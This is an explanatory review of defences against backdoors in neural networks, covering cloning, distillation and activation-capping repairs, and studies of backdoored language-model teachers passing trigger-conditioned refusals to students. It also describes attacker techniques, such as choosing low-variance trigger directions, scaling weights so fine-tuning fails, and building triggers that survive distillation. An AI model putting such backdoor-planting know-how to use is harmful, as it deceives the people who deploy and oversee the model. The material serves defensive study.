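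The attacker can also make fine-tuning useless in this model by multiplying both weights by 20. With $(20, -10)$ every answer is the same as before, but the hinge loss is zero on all clean inputs, so fine-tuning changes nothing, however long it runs.

### How much copying is safe

A clone that learns only from labels is just a new model trained on a small sample, which the owner could have had without MEDIC. Adding the cloning term $\lambda\,(w^*\!\cdot z - w\cdot z)^2$, where $w^*$ are the backdoored weights, pulls the clone towards $(1, -0.5)$. Xu and colleagues therefore prove removal only for a $\lambda$ below a certain limit. Minimising the combined loss for the numbers above gives these results:

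| $\lambda$ | Final weights | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (1.07, 0.33) | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | (1.04, −0.11) | 100% | 12% |
| 100 | (1.00, −0.46) | 100% | 92% |

The weak weight turns negative when $\lambda$ is about 8. The combined loss has a single lowest point, so fine-tuning with the same loss would eventually reach the same weights. In this model, a fresh start therefore determines the result only if there is no cloning term or training stops early. The loss of a deep network has many low points, so the start can matter more.

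MEDIC's experiments also use $\lambda = 10$, but it means something different there because the real cloning loss adds up weighted mismatches over thousands of neurons. Knowing $\lambda$ alone is therefore not enough to check the theorem's limit for such a network.

The experiments fit the general pattern, since raising $\lambda$ or dropping the importance weights left more of the backdoor in place. But even the full method didn't completely remove the Clean Label backdoor, so the guarantee from the two-feature model doesn't hold in the experiments.

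Importance weighting should help by weakening the pull on the backdoor's feature, and in the two-feature model the impact criterion does this. A typical change in the strong feature moves the score by 0.61, while one in the weak feature moves it by 0.03. The activation criterion treats the two features about equally. On the real Clean Label attack, however, the activation criterion accounted for most of the improvement. The two-feature model may therefore correctly predict that importance weights help but give the wrong mechanism.

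In language models, matching a teacher more closely can copy more of its backdoor. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained students from teachers that refused to answer when the prompt contained a trigger. Students that learned from text the teacher had written refused about 1% of triggered prompts, roughly as often as before training. Students that matched the teacher's full set of word probabilities refused up to 85.5%, though they had seen no backdoor examples. This is not a test of MEDIC, because the students began as pretrained models.

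### What a fresh start changes in a real network

The two-feature model keeps the features fixed and trains only the final weights. If real backdoors worked like that, resetting a network's last layer would remove them. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, using CIFAR-10 and four attacks that poisoned only 0.5% or 1% of the training data.

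| Repair | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Retrain only the last layer, from its old weights | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| Fine-tune the whole network | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| Reset the last layer, then fine-tune everything | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| Reset and freeze the last layer, retrain the features | 91.8% | 15.1% |

Replacing the last layer helped, but the backdoor mostly went away only when the features had to change too. Min and colleagues found that when little of the training data is poisoned, triggered images and clean images of the target class produce similar features inside the network. MEDIC resets every layer, which goes further than any of these repairs, and it needs the cloning loss to recover the lost accuracy.

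An experiment on removing unwanted skills also suggests that old weights can keep a skill that no longer shows in a model's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained two students to imitate a language model that had never learned Korean. One student started from random weights and the other from a model that knew Korean. Both ended up with nearly the same outputs as their teacher. When the researchers then trained both students on Korean text, the one with the old weights learned it much faster, while the one that started from random weights learned about as slowly as the teacher.

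Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, give a more general reason why clean training can miss a backdoor. They treat the backdoor and the clean task as two tasks that the network learns in sequence. In their idealised setting, if the weight changes for the clean task are at right angles to those that affect the network's outputs on triggered inputs, clean training leaves those outputs unchanged. They measured an angle of about 79 degrees for a BadNets model, and they count roughly 70 degrees as close enough to a right angle.

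In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for completely removing a backdoor by retraining. The repair task must align with the backdoor task and be orthogonal to the clean task. Fine-tuning on clean images does nearly the opposite. The condition applies to a network that already contains the backdoor, so a clone that starts from random weights avoids the problem, as long as the cloning loss doesn't reintroduce the backdoor.

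### When the trigger looks like something useful

The two-feature argument also assumes that the trigger uses a feature the model barely needs on clean data. Attackers often have good reason to choose such a feature. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, proved that when an attacker adds a fixed pattern to some of the training data of a simple classifier with squared loss, the most effective pattern lies in the direction in which clean data vary least. The classifier learns little from clean data in that direction, so the attacker can easily move its decision boundary. A deep network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes behaved the same way. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, had reached the similar result that the best direction is the one in which clean examples become rare most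 quickly.

Both results are about planting a backdoor efficiently, but an attacker who expects a repair may accept a less efficient trigger that is harder to separate from clean behaviour. A trigger may also exist without an attacker. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives the example of a tennis ball, which works as a natural trigger for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without assumptions about the data, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a rare but ordinary feature. Xu and colleagues accept this limit and assume that triggers differ clearly from normal inputs.

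Zhang and colleagues found that triggers made of ordinary objects evade most existing defences because the backdoor and the clean task share much of the network. They did not test MEDIC, which worked against this kind of trigger in the Adaptive 1 attack. Xu and colleagues explain that the objects matter for their own classes but not for the target class, so cloning does not train the network to connect them to the attacker's label. That seems plausible, and it suggests a weaker assumption than the two-feature model makes. The trigger may use important features, as long as clean images never link them to the target class.

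Even this weaker assumption can fail, because the old network's responses to clean images can carry traces of the backdoor. *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) found that students trained on clean images had an ASR of about 98% when the teacher's backdoor was tied into its clean behaviour, compared with about 4% when it was separate.

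## Distillation as a repair, and when the student inherits the backdoor

MEDIC is one of several repairs in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. These repairs differ in which network is the teacher, what weights the student starts from, which of the teacher's signals it must match and what data the owner needs. These choices also affect whether the student copies the backdoor, which can happen even when every training example is clean.

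### A cleaner model as the teacher

In neural attention distillation (NAD), which dates from 2021, the fine-tuned copy teaches the backdoored model itself. This student learns from the labels of the clean images, but it also has to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in the picture a layer is most active. If a layer has $C$ channels and channel $c$ produces the grid of activations $A_c$, the map is

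$$\sum_{c=1}^{C} |A_c|^p,$$

where a larger $p$ puts more emphasis on the strongest activations.

The weak point of NAD is its fine-tuned teacher, because fine-tuning often leaves the backdoor in place. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested both fine-tuning and NAD with 2,500 clean images in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*. On CIFAR-10 with the Clean Label attack, fine-tuning left an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.1% and NAD left 52.7%. On German traffic signs with the wave pattern, both left about 97%. But when the traffic-sign model had a BadNets backdoor, fine-tuning left almost 100% and NAD only 9.2%, so the student can end up much cleaner than a fine-tuned model.

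W2SDefense, a 2024 method for text models, uses a teacher that never had the backdoor. The owner trains BERT, a fairly small language model, on a large clean dataset for the same task, then uses BERT to teach the poisoned model. An owner with that much clean data could use the new BERT model instead, so the method makes most sense when the poisoned model is larger and more capable. In tests reported in *BeDKD* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), W2SDefense left an average ASR of 3.3% on news articles, 17.6% on a smaller collection of offensive posts and 27.3% on film reviews.

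### The suspect model as the teacher

Pang and colleagues' own repair needs no labels, because the student learns to match the suspect model's output probabilities on clean images. The student starts as a copy of the suspect model with some of its weights replaced by random values. In ResNet-18, the owner replaces 1% of the weights in the earliest layers, rising to 27% in the last blocks, and 10% in the final layer.

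The reasoning is that early layers hold general visual features, which are hard to relearn from a small sample, while resetting later layers can break the link between trigger and label. When Pang and colleagues reversed the pattern and reset mostly early layers, accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 91.6% for the original pattern. Resetting the same share of every layer worked almost as well as the original, with 91.4% accuracy and an ASR of 3.9%, compared with the original's 3.7%. The exact pattern therefore matters little as long as most of the early weights are kept.

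MIMIC, Han and colleagues' competing method for encoders, starts the student from random weights, as MEDIC does. It trains the student to match the teacher's final features and attention maps. It also uses a contrastive loss, a standard way to train encoders without labels, which gives two altered versions of the same picture similar features and different pictures dissimilar features.

MIMIC decides how strongly to match each layer by estimating its mutual information with the final features, meaning how much knowing the layer's output reduces uncertainty about those features. If $m_l$ is this estimate for layer $l$, and $\bar m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation over all layers, the layer's weight is

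$$\beta_l = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1\,\frac{m_l-\bar m}{\sigma_m},$$

with constants $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$. Later layers get more weight. Han and colleagues prove that mutual information with the final features cannot fall from one layer to the next, since each layer works only on the output of the layer before. That would be equally true for triggered images, so the theorem can't separate useful skills from the backdoor. Their measurements are better evidence, because on triggered images the mutual information stayed negligible in every layer.

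Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DHBE*, remove the need for real images altogether. The student starts as an exact copy of the backdoored teacher. One extra network generates artificial images on which the two models disagree as much as possible, and the student learns to match the teacher on them. Another generates small patches that change the student's output as much as possible, and the student learns to ignore them. With teacher $T$, student $S$, artificial images $x$ from generator $G$ and patches $p$ from generator $G_p$, the objective is

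$$\max_{G,\,G_p}\;\min_S\;\; \mathbb{E}\,\|T(x)-S(x)\|_1 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|S(x)-S(x+p)\|_1, \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

Yan and colleagues point out that without the patch term, the student would learn the backdoor too, because it has to match the teacher over the whole input space.

DHBE assumes that a trigger changes the image far less than turning it into another class would. A generated patch of 5×5 pixels can change a colour image by at most 75 units in total, while Yan and colleagues estimate a distance of about 283 between cats and dogs, the closest classes in CIFAR-10. All the triggers in the main comparison are patches of 5×5 pixels or smaller, so they suit this assumption. The repair takes about six hours on one graphics card, compared with 15 minutes for MEDIC.

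### Repairs that need the poisoned training data

Both 2025 methods assume the owner still has the data the attacker tampered with, so they don't help someone who only downloaded the finished model.

BeDKD uses a few clean texts to find some of the poisoned texts in the training set. The owner copies the poisoned model and trains the copy on the clean texts with deliberately wrong labels, while an extra loss keeps its outputs and internal state close to the original's. This training damages the copy's performance on the clean task more than it damages the backdoor. The owner then runs both models on the training set and flags texts on which their predictions hardly differ.

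The search misses about half the poisoned texts when the trigger is a writing style, but it wrongly flags only 1.5% of the clean ones. This is enough for BeDKD, which needs only 32 poisoned examples. The student, another copy of the poisoned model, alternates between learning to match the original model on clean texts and learning to differ from it on the flagged texts.

In *NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025), the owner trains two models on the poisoned data. The first is trained normally and learns the backdoor. Given an image of a dog with the trigger, it outputs "truck", but its second-ranked class is usually "dog". For the BadNets trigger, the correct class was among its top two more than 80% of the time. The second model is therefore trained on the first model's probabilities with the labelled class left out.

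This step alone reduced the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 only from 94.4% to 78.3%. The two models then train together on the clean sample. The second learns to match the first's output probabilities, and the first learns to match the second's internal activations. The owner keeps the second model.

Huo and Wolter also measured accuracy on triggered inputs, which averaged 74.3% after their repair and 65.6% after NAD. For the reflection trigger, their repair reduced the ASR to 3.6%, but the model classified only 43.7% of the triggered images correctly. The reflection may hide part of the picture, so the backdoor may not cause all of these errors.

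The table gives one main result for each method, averaged over several attacks or classifiers.

| Repair | Year | Student starts as | Clean data | ASR before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 2021 | Backdoored model | 2,500 labelled images | 97.2%, 11.3% | 92.7%, 91.8% |
| Partial reset (Pang and colleagues) | 2022 | Backdoored model, partly reset | 2,500 unlabelled images | 97.2%, 3.7% | 92.7%, 91.6% |
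| DHBE | 2023 | Backdoored model | None | 87.3%, 1.6% | 95.0%, 94.3% |
| MIMIC | 2024 | Random weights | 2,000 unlabelled images | 97.7%, 8.1% | 76.3%, 76.8% |
| W2SDefense | 2024 | Backdoored model | Large labelled text set | 96.0%, 27.3% | 90.3%, 90.5% |
| BeDKD | 2025 | Backdoored model | 640 labelled texts, plus the poisoned set | 96.0%, 1.8% | 90.3%, 90.6% |
| NT-ML | 2025 | Model trained on poisoned data | 5% of the training set, plus the poisoned set | 94.4%, 3.3% | 91.1%, 88.0% |

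Only two pairs of rows come from the same tests: NAD with the partial reset, and W2SDefense with BeDKD. In both pairs, the developers of the better-scoring method ran the comparison.

### When clean images carry the backdoor over

A student trained from random weights can still inherit the backdoor. Han and colleagues trained a version of MIMIC that matched only the teacher's final features and used the contrastive loss, without the attention maps. Although this student started from random weights and trained on the defender's small clean set, a traffic-sign classifier built on it had an ASR of 69.0%, compared with 1.4% for the full method. They tested this on one encoder and one task, but the gap is too large to be ordinary error. It is also consistent with MEDIC's tests, where cloning without importance weights left an ASR of 36%.

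Han and colleagues also attribute the backdoor's transfer to the student copying the teacher too completely. DHBE starts from a fully backdoored student but still removes most of the backdoor, because its patch term directly counters small triggers.

The choice of images also matters. Pang and colleagues repaired CIFAR-10 models with images from other datasets, which an owner could gather without access to the training data. The table shows the remaining ASR for two of the six attacks and the average over all six.

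| Images used for the repair | Blended noise | Warp | Average ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 from CIFAR-10 | 4.9% | 9.9% | 3.7% | 91.6% |
| 2,500 traffic signs | 6.7% | 83.9% | 18.0% | 82.6% |
| 2,500 from Tiny-ImageNet (varied photographs) | 61.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% | 91.1% |
| 20,000 from 1,000 ImageNet classes | 11.9% | 22.6% | 9.7% | 92.0% |

None of these images contained the attacker's trigger, but Pang and colleagues suspect that some resemble it by accident. The simple circles and triangles of traffic signs may set off the warp backdoor, and photographs from the internet may contain faint noise like that of the blended trigger. The teacher would then show its backdoor behaviour and the student would copy it. They did not test this directly, but adding more images from the two photograph collections raised the ASR of the blended, wave and warp attacks, which suggests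 that more clean data does not always help. Drawing the same number of images from more classes tended to lower ASR.

Distillation can also preserve a backdoor that the student already has. Wu and colleagues used clean film reviews to distill poisoned text models into copies of themselves. The attack success rate then averaged 92.9%, compared with 66.5% after fine-tuning. Each copy's outputs already matched its teacher's, so distillation provided little training signal to change it.

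### What language models pass on without seeing the trigger

Two studies from 2026 measure backdoor inheritance in language models. Neither tests distillation as a repair, because the students start as clean pretrained models, but the clean start makes it easier to see what comes from the teacher.

Mansurov and colleagues compared two kinds of transfer data as well as the two signals, text and word probabilities. One dataset had 3,000 ordinary questions, and the other had 3,000 number sequences generated by the teacher. The teachers were Qwen and Gemma models with up to 4 billion parameters, and the students were the same size or smaller. The table shows how often students refused triggered prompts, averaged over four students and four triggers. Before distillation, they refused 2.2% of the time.

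| Transfer data | Student learns from the text | Student matches word probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Number sequences | 2.1% | 9.9% |
| Ordinary questions | 1.3% | 31.0% |

The refusal rate also depended on the trigger. In distillation with ordinary questions and word probabilities, one trigger designed to survive distillation produced refusals 57.5% of the time, while the other three averaged about 22%. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) had found in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* that standard language-model backdoors mostly fail to pass through distillation on clean data, but that attackers can build ones that do. These backdoors use triggers whose parts are each common in the transfer data, though the whole trigger rarely occurs there.

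Useful knowledge passed to the students much more easily. Mansurov and colleagues trained other teachers on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test. Students that learned from these teachers' answers to ordinary questions improved from 26.3% to 31.1% on the test, and students that matched the teachers' word probabilities reached the same average. Matching probabilities therefore transferred more of the backdoor here, but no more of the skill. The skill result is less certain than the backdoor result because the version of the test they used has only about 200 questions and most settings had a single training run.

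Mansurov and colleagues also found that a common way to measure ASR can miss an inherited backdoor. Counting only responses that contained the teacher's exact refusal sentence gave 0% for every student, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts, because the students had learned to refuse in their own words. The higher figures come from a language model that judged whether each response was a refusal, and it agreed with human labels on 98% of a sample of 50.

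### What the student learns from triggered data

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, studied the opposite case, where the transfer data contain the trigger. Their trigger, the letter pair "tq", made the teacher give a fixed refusal. They put it either at a random place in the instruction or at the end. For each placement, they trained three teachers in each of three model families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) and distilled each teacher into a smaller model, giving nine teacher–student pairs. The students trained on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger, and learned from both the teacher's text and its word probabilities.

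They also trained control students without a teacher. These were trained on the same prompts, with human-written answers to the clean ones and the refusal as the answer to the triggered ones. If a control student learns the backdoor, the poisoned examples are enough to explain it.

Sumit and colleagues also tested six other letter pairs, such as "zx", to check whether a model responds to the trigger itself or to any odd string. Selectivity is the refusal rate for the real trigger minus the average rate for these six pairs. The table gives it in percentage points.

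| Family and trigger placement | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 45.0 | −2.6 | −1.2 |
| Llama, random | 61.2 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemma, random | 85.8 | 53.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen, at the end | 0.5 | 51.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama, at the end | 29.4 | 91.0 | 88.6 |
| Gemma, at the end | 86.6 | 80.5 | 77.1 |

With random placement, all nine students were less selective than their teachers, but for different reasons. The Qwen students refused only 16% of triggered prompts, so the backdoor had largely failed to transfer. The Gemma students still refused 79% of them, but their backdoor had become broader, with refusals of the other letter pairs rising from 14% to 26%.

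With the trigger at the end, Llama and Gemma students learned almost the same backdoor with or without a teacher, so a perfectly clean teacher would not have protected them. The Qwen student, the smallest, needed the teacher to learn the backdoor. Qwen students were also more selective than their teachers. The teachers refused after almost any letter pair at the end of a prompt, while the students refused 95% of the time for "tq" and 44% of the time for other pairs.

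Qwen students that learned only from the teacher's text, without its word probabilities, still refused 62% of triggered prompts, compared with about 10% for students without a teacher. Both groups had the same 150 poisoned examples, so the difference came from the 2,850 clean answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student can fit text from a related model more easily than human writing, which leaves it more capacity to learn the poisoned examples. If so, clean answers can help a backdoor form even when they contain no trace of it.

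The data also determined where in a prompt the trigger worked. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end also refused when it was inside the instruction, at rates of 44%, 84% and 89%. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of the time when the trigger was inside the instruction, but 85% to 88% when it was at the end. A test with the trigger inside the instruction would have made these students look nearly clean.

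In the Qwen tests with the trigger at the end, selectivity jumped from below 1 point with 60 poisoned prompts to 51 points with 150, and 300 made little further difference. When the transfer data contained no triggers, selectivity was almost exactly zero in every family. But Sumit and colleagues counted only responses that began with the exact refusal, and a similar measure missed every inherited refusal in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, so some of these students may have refused in other words.

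### Choosing the data and the signals

When an owner repairs a model by imitation, the transfer data need as much scrutiny as the teacher. Enough triggered examples with the attacker's answers can plant the backdoor again, even when the teacher is clean, as in W2SDefense. If the suspect model generates the answers, the attacker only needs to get triggered prompts into the data. This is a risk when the original data are unavailable and the owner collects prompts or images from public sources. The amount of poisoned data a repair can tolerate varies, and Han and colleagues report that MIMIC still lowered ASR when a quarter of the defender's images were poisoned.

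Data without the trigger are safer, but they should also resemble the model's normal inputs. In Pang and colleagues' tests, distillation with 2,500 images from the model's own domain removed more of the backdoor on average than distillation with 20,000 varied photographs.

Choosing which of the teacher's signals the student should learn from is harder, because a simpler signal is not always safer. For language models, training on the teacher's text passed on far less of the backdoor than training on its word probabilities. For image classifiers, Pang and colleagues compared training on the teacher's full probabilities with training on its top answer alone. On CIFAR-10 images, using only the top answer gave a slightly lower average ASR, 2.8% instead of 3.7%, but lowered accuracy by about one point. On Tiny-ImageNet photographs, it did slightly worse on both measures. In MIMIC, matching attention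 maps as well as the final features sharply reduced how much of the backdoor the student inherited.

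## Capping each neuron's activation

UNIT gives each neuron a cap, an upper limit on its activation, and clips any higher value to the cap. It leaves the suspect model's weights unchanged and trains no student network, which can learn the backdoor from whatever it copies. This works if the trigger needs activations above the caps and clean images mostly don't. *PAD-FT* (2024) traces clipping to an earlier method that also set its upper limits from clean data.

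### How far the trigger pushes a neuron

Cheng and colleagues compared a clean ResNet-18 with versions backdoored by eleven attacks. In the twelfth layer of each network, they used Shap, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to an output, to find the 1% of neurons that mattered most on triggered images. They recorded those neurons' activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. The triggered images produced much higher activations than the clean ones in the backdoored networks, but the two sets of values overlapped in the clean network, which had not learned to respond to the BadNets trigger used to test it.

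The comparison slightly favours the method. Neurons chosen for their importance on triggered images are likely to behave unusually on those images, and the published plots summarise the group statistically instead of showing each neuron. The owner can't repeat the selection, because it requires the trigger. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) warns that assumptions about which neurons carry a backdoor are unreliable, because the location depends on how the attacker plants it. UNIT caps neurons throughout the network, including harmless ones, so it doesn't need to identify those that carry the backdoor. It still assumes that the backdoor works by raising activations.

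Cheng and colleagues also have some evidence that pruning fails because the same neurons contribute to both clean accuracy and the backdoor. They took a model with the Reflection backdoor and pruned more and more of its neurons with reconstructive neuron pruning, a 2023 method. Clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) fell together, so no amount of pruning removed the backdoor without a substantial loss of clean accuracy. A cap can keep a neuron's ordinary activations and remove only the excess.

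### Why one rule for all neurons fails

The simplest way to set the caps is to measure the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activation on the clean sample, then set each cap the same number of standard deviations above that neuron's mean. Cheng and colleagues tried this on DFST, an attack whose trigger makes the whole image look sunny. According to *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2020), the attacker also trains the model not to rely on simple features of the trigger, so the backdoor relies on more abstract ones. Three of UNIT's developers had also worked on DFST and knew it was a hard case.

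| Caps | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 99.8% |
| 3.5 deviations above the mean | 90% | 20% |
| 1.5 deviations above the mean | 40% | 4% |
| Separate caps found by UNIT | 91.6% | 4.0% |

If activations followed a bell curve, capping them at 1.5 standard deviations above the mean would clip about 7% of each neuron's values on clean inputs. These are the strongest values, and probably often the most informative. Each layer also receives the altered output of the previous layer, so the damage builds up.

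If clean activations followed a bell curve, caps at 3.5 standard deviations above the mean would cut only about one value in 4,300. These caps lowered accuracy by about 2 points, so real activations must reach high values more often than the curve predicts. That is plausible for ReLU neurons, many of which output zero on most images and are strongly active on a few. Such neurons need loose caps, but neurons that only the backdoor uses can have very tight ones, and no single rule for setting caps provides both.

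### How UNIT finds the caps

Let $a_k(x)$ be the activation of neuron $k$ on image $x$, and $c_k$ its cap. The capped activation is

$$\hat a_k(x) = \min\big(a_k(x),\, c_k\big).$$

In a convolutional layer, each position in the image can have its own cap. With 2,500 clean images, the owner uses 2,000 to adjust the caps and 500, the validation images, to check accuracy. UNIT first measures the uncapped network's accuracy on the validation images. It then sets loose starting caps from each neuron's mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$:

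$$c_k = \mu_k + 4\sigma_k.$$

The loss combines the usual classification loss $\ell$ of the capped network with a penalty on the total size of the caps:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell(x_j, y_j) + \alpha \sum_k c_k, \qquad \alpha = 0.001 \text{ at the start}.$$

UNIT then repeats the following 50 times:

1. Adjust the caps, and nothing else, to lower the loss on the 2,000 images.
2. Measure the capped network's accuracy on the 500 validation images.
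3. If accuracy is more than 2 points below its original level, halve $\alpha$. Otherwise, double it.
4. If accuracy is within the allowance and the total size of the caps is the smallest so far, save the caps.

The repaired model uses the saved caps.

Doubling makes the penalty grow quickly, raising $\alpha$ from 0.001 to about 1 after ten consecutive steps within the allowance. The caps keep tightening until accuracy falls too far. Halving $\alpha$ then lets the classification loss loosen them where needed to classify clean images.

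### One neuron and its cap

Suppose a neuron's activation has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 on clean images, and the trigger raises it to 6.0. The neuron's cap starts at $1.0 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$. A neuron in the next layer multiplies this activation by a weight of 0.5. The table shows how much extra input the trigger gives the next neuron.

| Repair | Activation, average clean image | Activation, triggered image | Extra input to the next neuron |
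|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Cap at 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Cap at 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Pruning | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The starting cap removes about three-quarters of the trigger's effect before any adjustment. Pruning the neuron removes all of the effect, but also removes the neuron's response to clean images.

Whether the cap then moves up or down depends on the rate at which the loss changes with it:

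$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = \alpha + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j:\,a(x_j) > c} \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial \hat a(x_j)}.$$

The sum includes only images whose activation exceeds the cap. If this neuron's activations follow a bell curve, probably none of the 2,000 clean images exceed a cap of 2.2, so only the penalty acts and the cap falls. About 45 images exceed a cap of 1.6. If their high activations helped the network classify them, the sum is negative and pushes the cap back up. For a neuron that only the backdoor uses, the sum stays near zero and the cap can keep falling.

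It is hard to tell from the paper how far this cap would move. UNIT uses Adam, a standard optimiser that changes each cap by roughly the learning rate, here 0.001, at every update. With one update per step, the cap would fall only from 2.2 to about 2.15. If each step is instead a full pass through the 2,000 images in batches of 128, the default in the code that Cheng and colleagues published, there are 16 updates per step and the cap could fall as far as 1.4. All caps move by similar absolute amounts, so the adjustment is relatively large for neurons whose activations vary little.

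The published code also defaults to 300 steps and an allowance of 3 points, so running it unchanged does not use the paper's settings.

### What a 2% allowance means

On 500 validation images, 2% is ten images, and the standard error for a network with 94% accuracy is about one percentage point, or five images. UNIT compares the same images before and after capping, which cancels some of this error. But it tries up to 50 sets of caps and keeps the tightest one that passes, so it tends to select caps that passed partly by luck. The validation images also come from the model's training data, and the model may handle those more reliably than new images.

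On the CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy fell by more than 2 points for 11 of the 14 attacks. The average loss was 2.5 points, so the real loss can exceed the allowance.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the allowance on one attack, Trojan. The second column below is worked out from the 500 validation images.

| Allowance | Validation images it permits UNIT to lose | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
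| No repair | – | 94.7% | 100.0% |
| 0.01% | 0 | 94.1% | 4.0% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 93.9% | 3.6% |
| 2% | 10 | 92.4% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 25 | 88.4% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 50 | 84.2% | 1.1% |

The two smallest allowances impose the same condition, because misclassifying one more image would already lower validation accuracy by 0.2%. The small difference between their results must therefore have another cause, such as chance. Against this attack, UNIT achieves most of its effect without any drop in validation accuracy, and allowances above 2% reduce accuracy by much more than the added protection justifies.

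The Trojan attack is the most favourable case for a cap, though, because the attacker designs the trigger to drive chosen neurons to high values. A backdoor that is harder to remove might need a larger allowance.

### Results on fourteen attacks

Cheng and colleagues tested UNIT with the same ResNet-18 architecture and 5% clean sample as the older repairs. UNIT reduced average ASR from 98.4% to 3.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 91.8%. SEAM, the best of the seven older repairs, left an ASR of 8.1% and an accuracy of 91.5%. The table lists the remaining ASR for each attack, alongside the older repair that did best against it.

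| Attack | Before | SEAM | Best older repair | UNIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0% | 1.1% | 0.3% (Neural Cleanse) | 0.8% |
| Trojan | 100.0% | 12.7% | 4.0% (Neural Cleanse) | 2.2% |
| Clean Label | 98.5% | 23.0% | 1.8% (Neural Cleanse) | 1.1% |
| Dynamic (varying triggers) | 100.0% | 3.2% | 1.6% (I-BAU) | 1.5% |
| Input-aware | 98.0% | 1.2% | 1.1% (Neural Cleanse) | 1.0% |
| Reflection | 99.3% | 21.4% | 21.4% (SEAM) | 6.6% |
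| Wave pattern (SIG) | 99.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% (SEAM) | 1.7% |
| Blended noise | 100.0% | 1.8% | 1.5% (Neural Cleanse) | 1.2% |
| Warp | 99.8% | 1.4% | 0.6% (ANP) | 2.4% |
| ISSBA (invisible, input-specific) | 100.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% (Neural Cleanse) | 1.6% |
| LIRA (learned, input-specific) | 100.0% | 3.0% | 1.2% (Neural Cleanse) | 0.6% |
| Instagram filter | 99.6% | 5.9% | 5.1% (ANP) | 5.0% |
| DFST | 99.8% | 12.9% | 6.2% (I-BAU) | 4.0% |
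| Adap-Blend | 82.8% | 24.2% | 18.3% (Neural Cleanse) | 15.0% |

UNIT had the lowest ASR on ten attacks, often by a small margin. Most of its lead over SEAM comes from five attacks: Clean Label, Reflection, Trojan, Adap-Blend and DFST. On the other nine, SEAM's ASR averaged 2.4% and UNIT's 1.8%. Using the best older repair for each attack would have given an average ASR of 4.6%, not much worse than UNIT's, but in practice no owner knows which repair that is. Neural Cleanse, the best older repair on eight attacks, barely worked on two others.

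Five of the older repairs beat UNIT on the warp attack. Cheng and colleagues explain that warps affect the whole image, differ from one image to the next and resemble natural features, which makes the triggered activations harder to tell apart from clean ones.

The paper gives one figure per attack and doesn't report how much results vary between runs. A separate test of the optimiser's settings gives some idea of this variation, because the same default settings left an ASR of 4.9% on another ResNet-18 with the blended-noise backdoor, compared with 1.2% in the table. A lead of a few tenths of a point is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

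UNIT's baselines don't include MEDIC, although five of UNIT's developers had worked on it. On Clean Label, UNIT left an ASR of 1.1% and MEDIC left 16.8%, but these results aren't directly comparable because Fine-Pruning also did far better in UNIT's tests than in MEDIC's.

### Speed, other networks and smaller samples

Finding the caps took about 20 seconds for ResNet-18 and about a minute for ResNet-101, a much deeper network. MEDIC usually takes about 15 minutes. The capped ResNet-18 classified 10,000 images in 2.86 seconds, and the uncapped one took 2.79 seconds. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

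Cheng and colleagues also tested UNIT on three other image datasets and five other convolutional networks, and ASR usually fell to near zero. They then fine-tuned a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them through attention layers, on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets trigger. Capping activations in each attention layer reduced ASR from 100% to 5.8% and accuracy from 98.4% to about 95.2%. This result is promising but weaker than the one on ResNet-18, where UNIT removes BadNets easily, reducing ASR to 0.8% and lowering accuracy by 2.3 points. For language models, *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) later applied limits to features that a separate network extracts from the activations.

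The size of the clean sample matters more for some backdoors than for others.

| Clean images | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR | ASR on Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 91.9% | 3.0% | 18.4% |
| 2,500 | 91.8% | 3.2% | 15.0% |
| 500 | 89.4% | 5.9% | 47.6% |
| 50 | 87.6% | 8.4% | 58.6% |

With only 50 images, the method reaches a remarkably low average ASR of 8.4%, but it can hardly control accuracy. This is because only ten of those images are left for validation, so each one accounts for 10 percentage points of validation accuracy.

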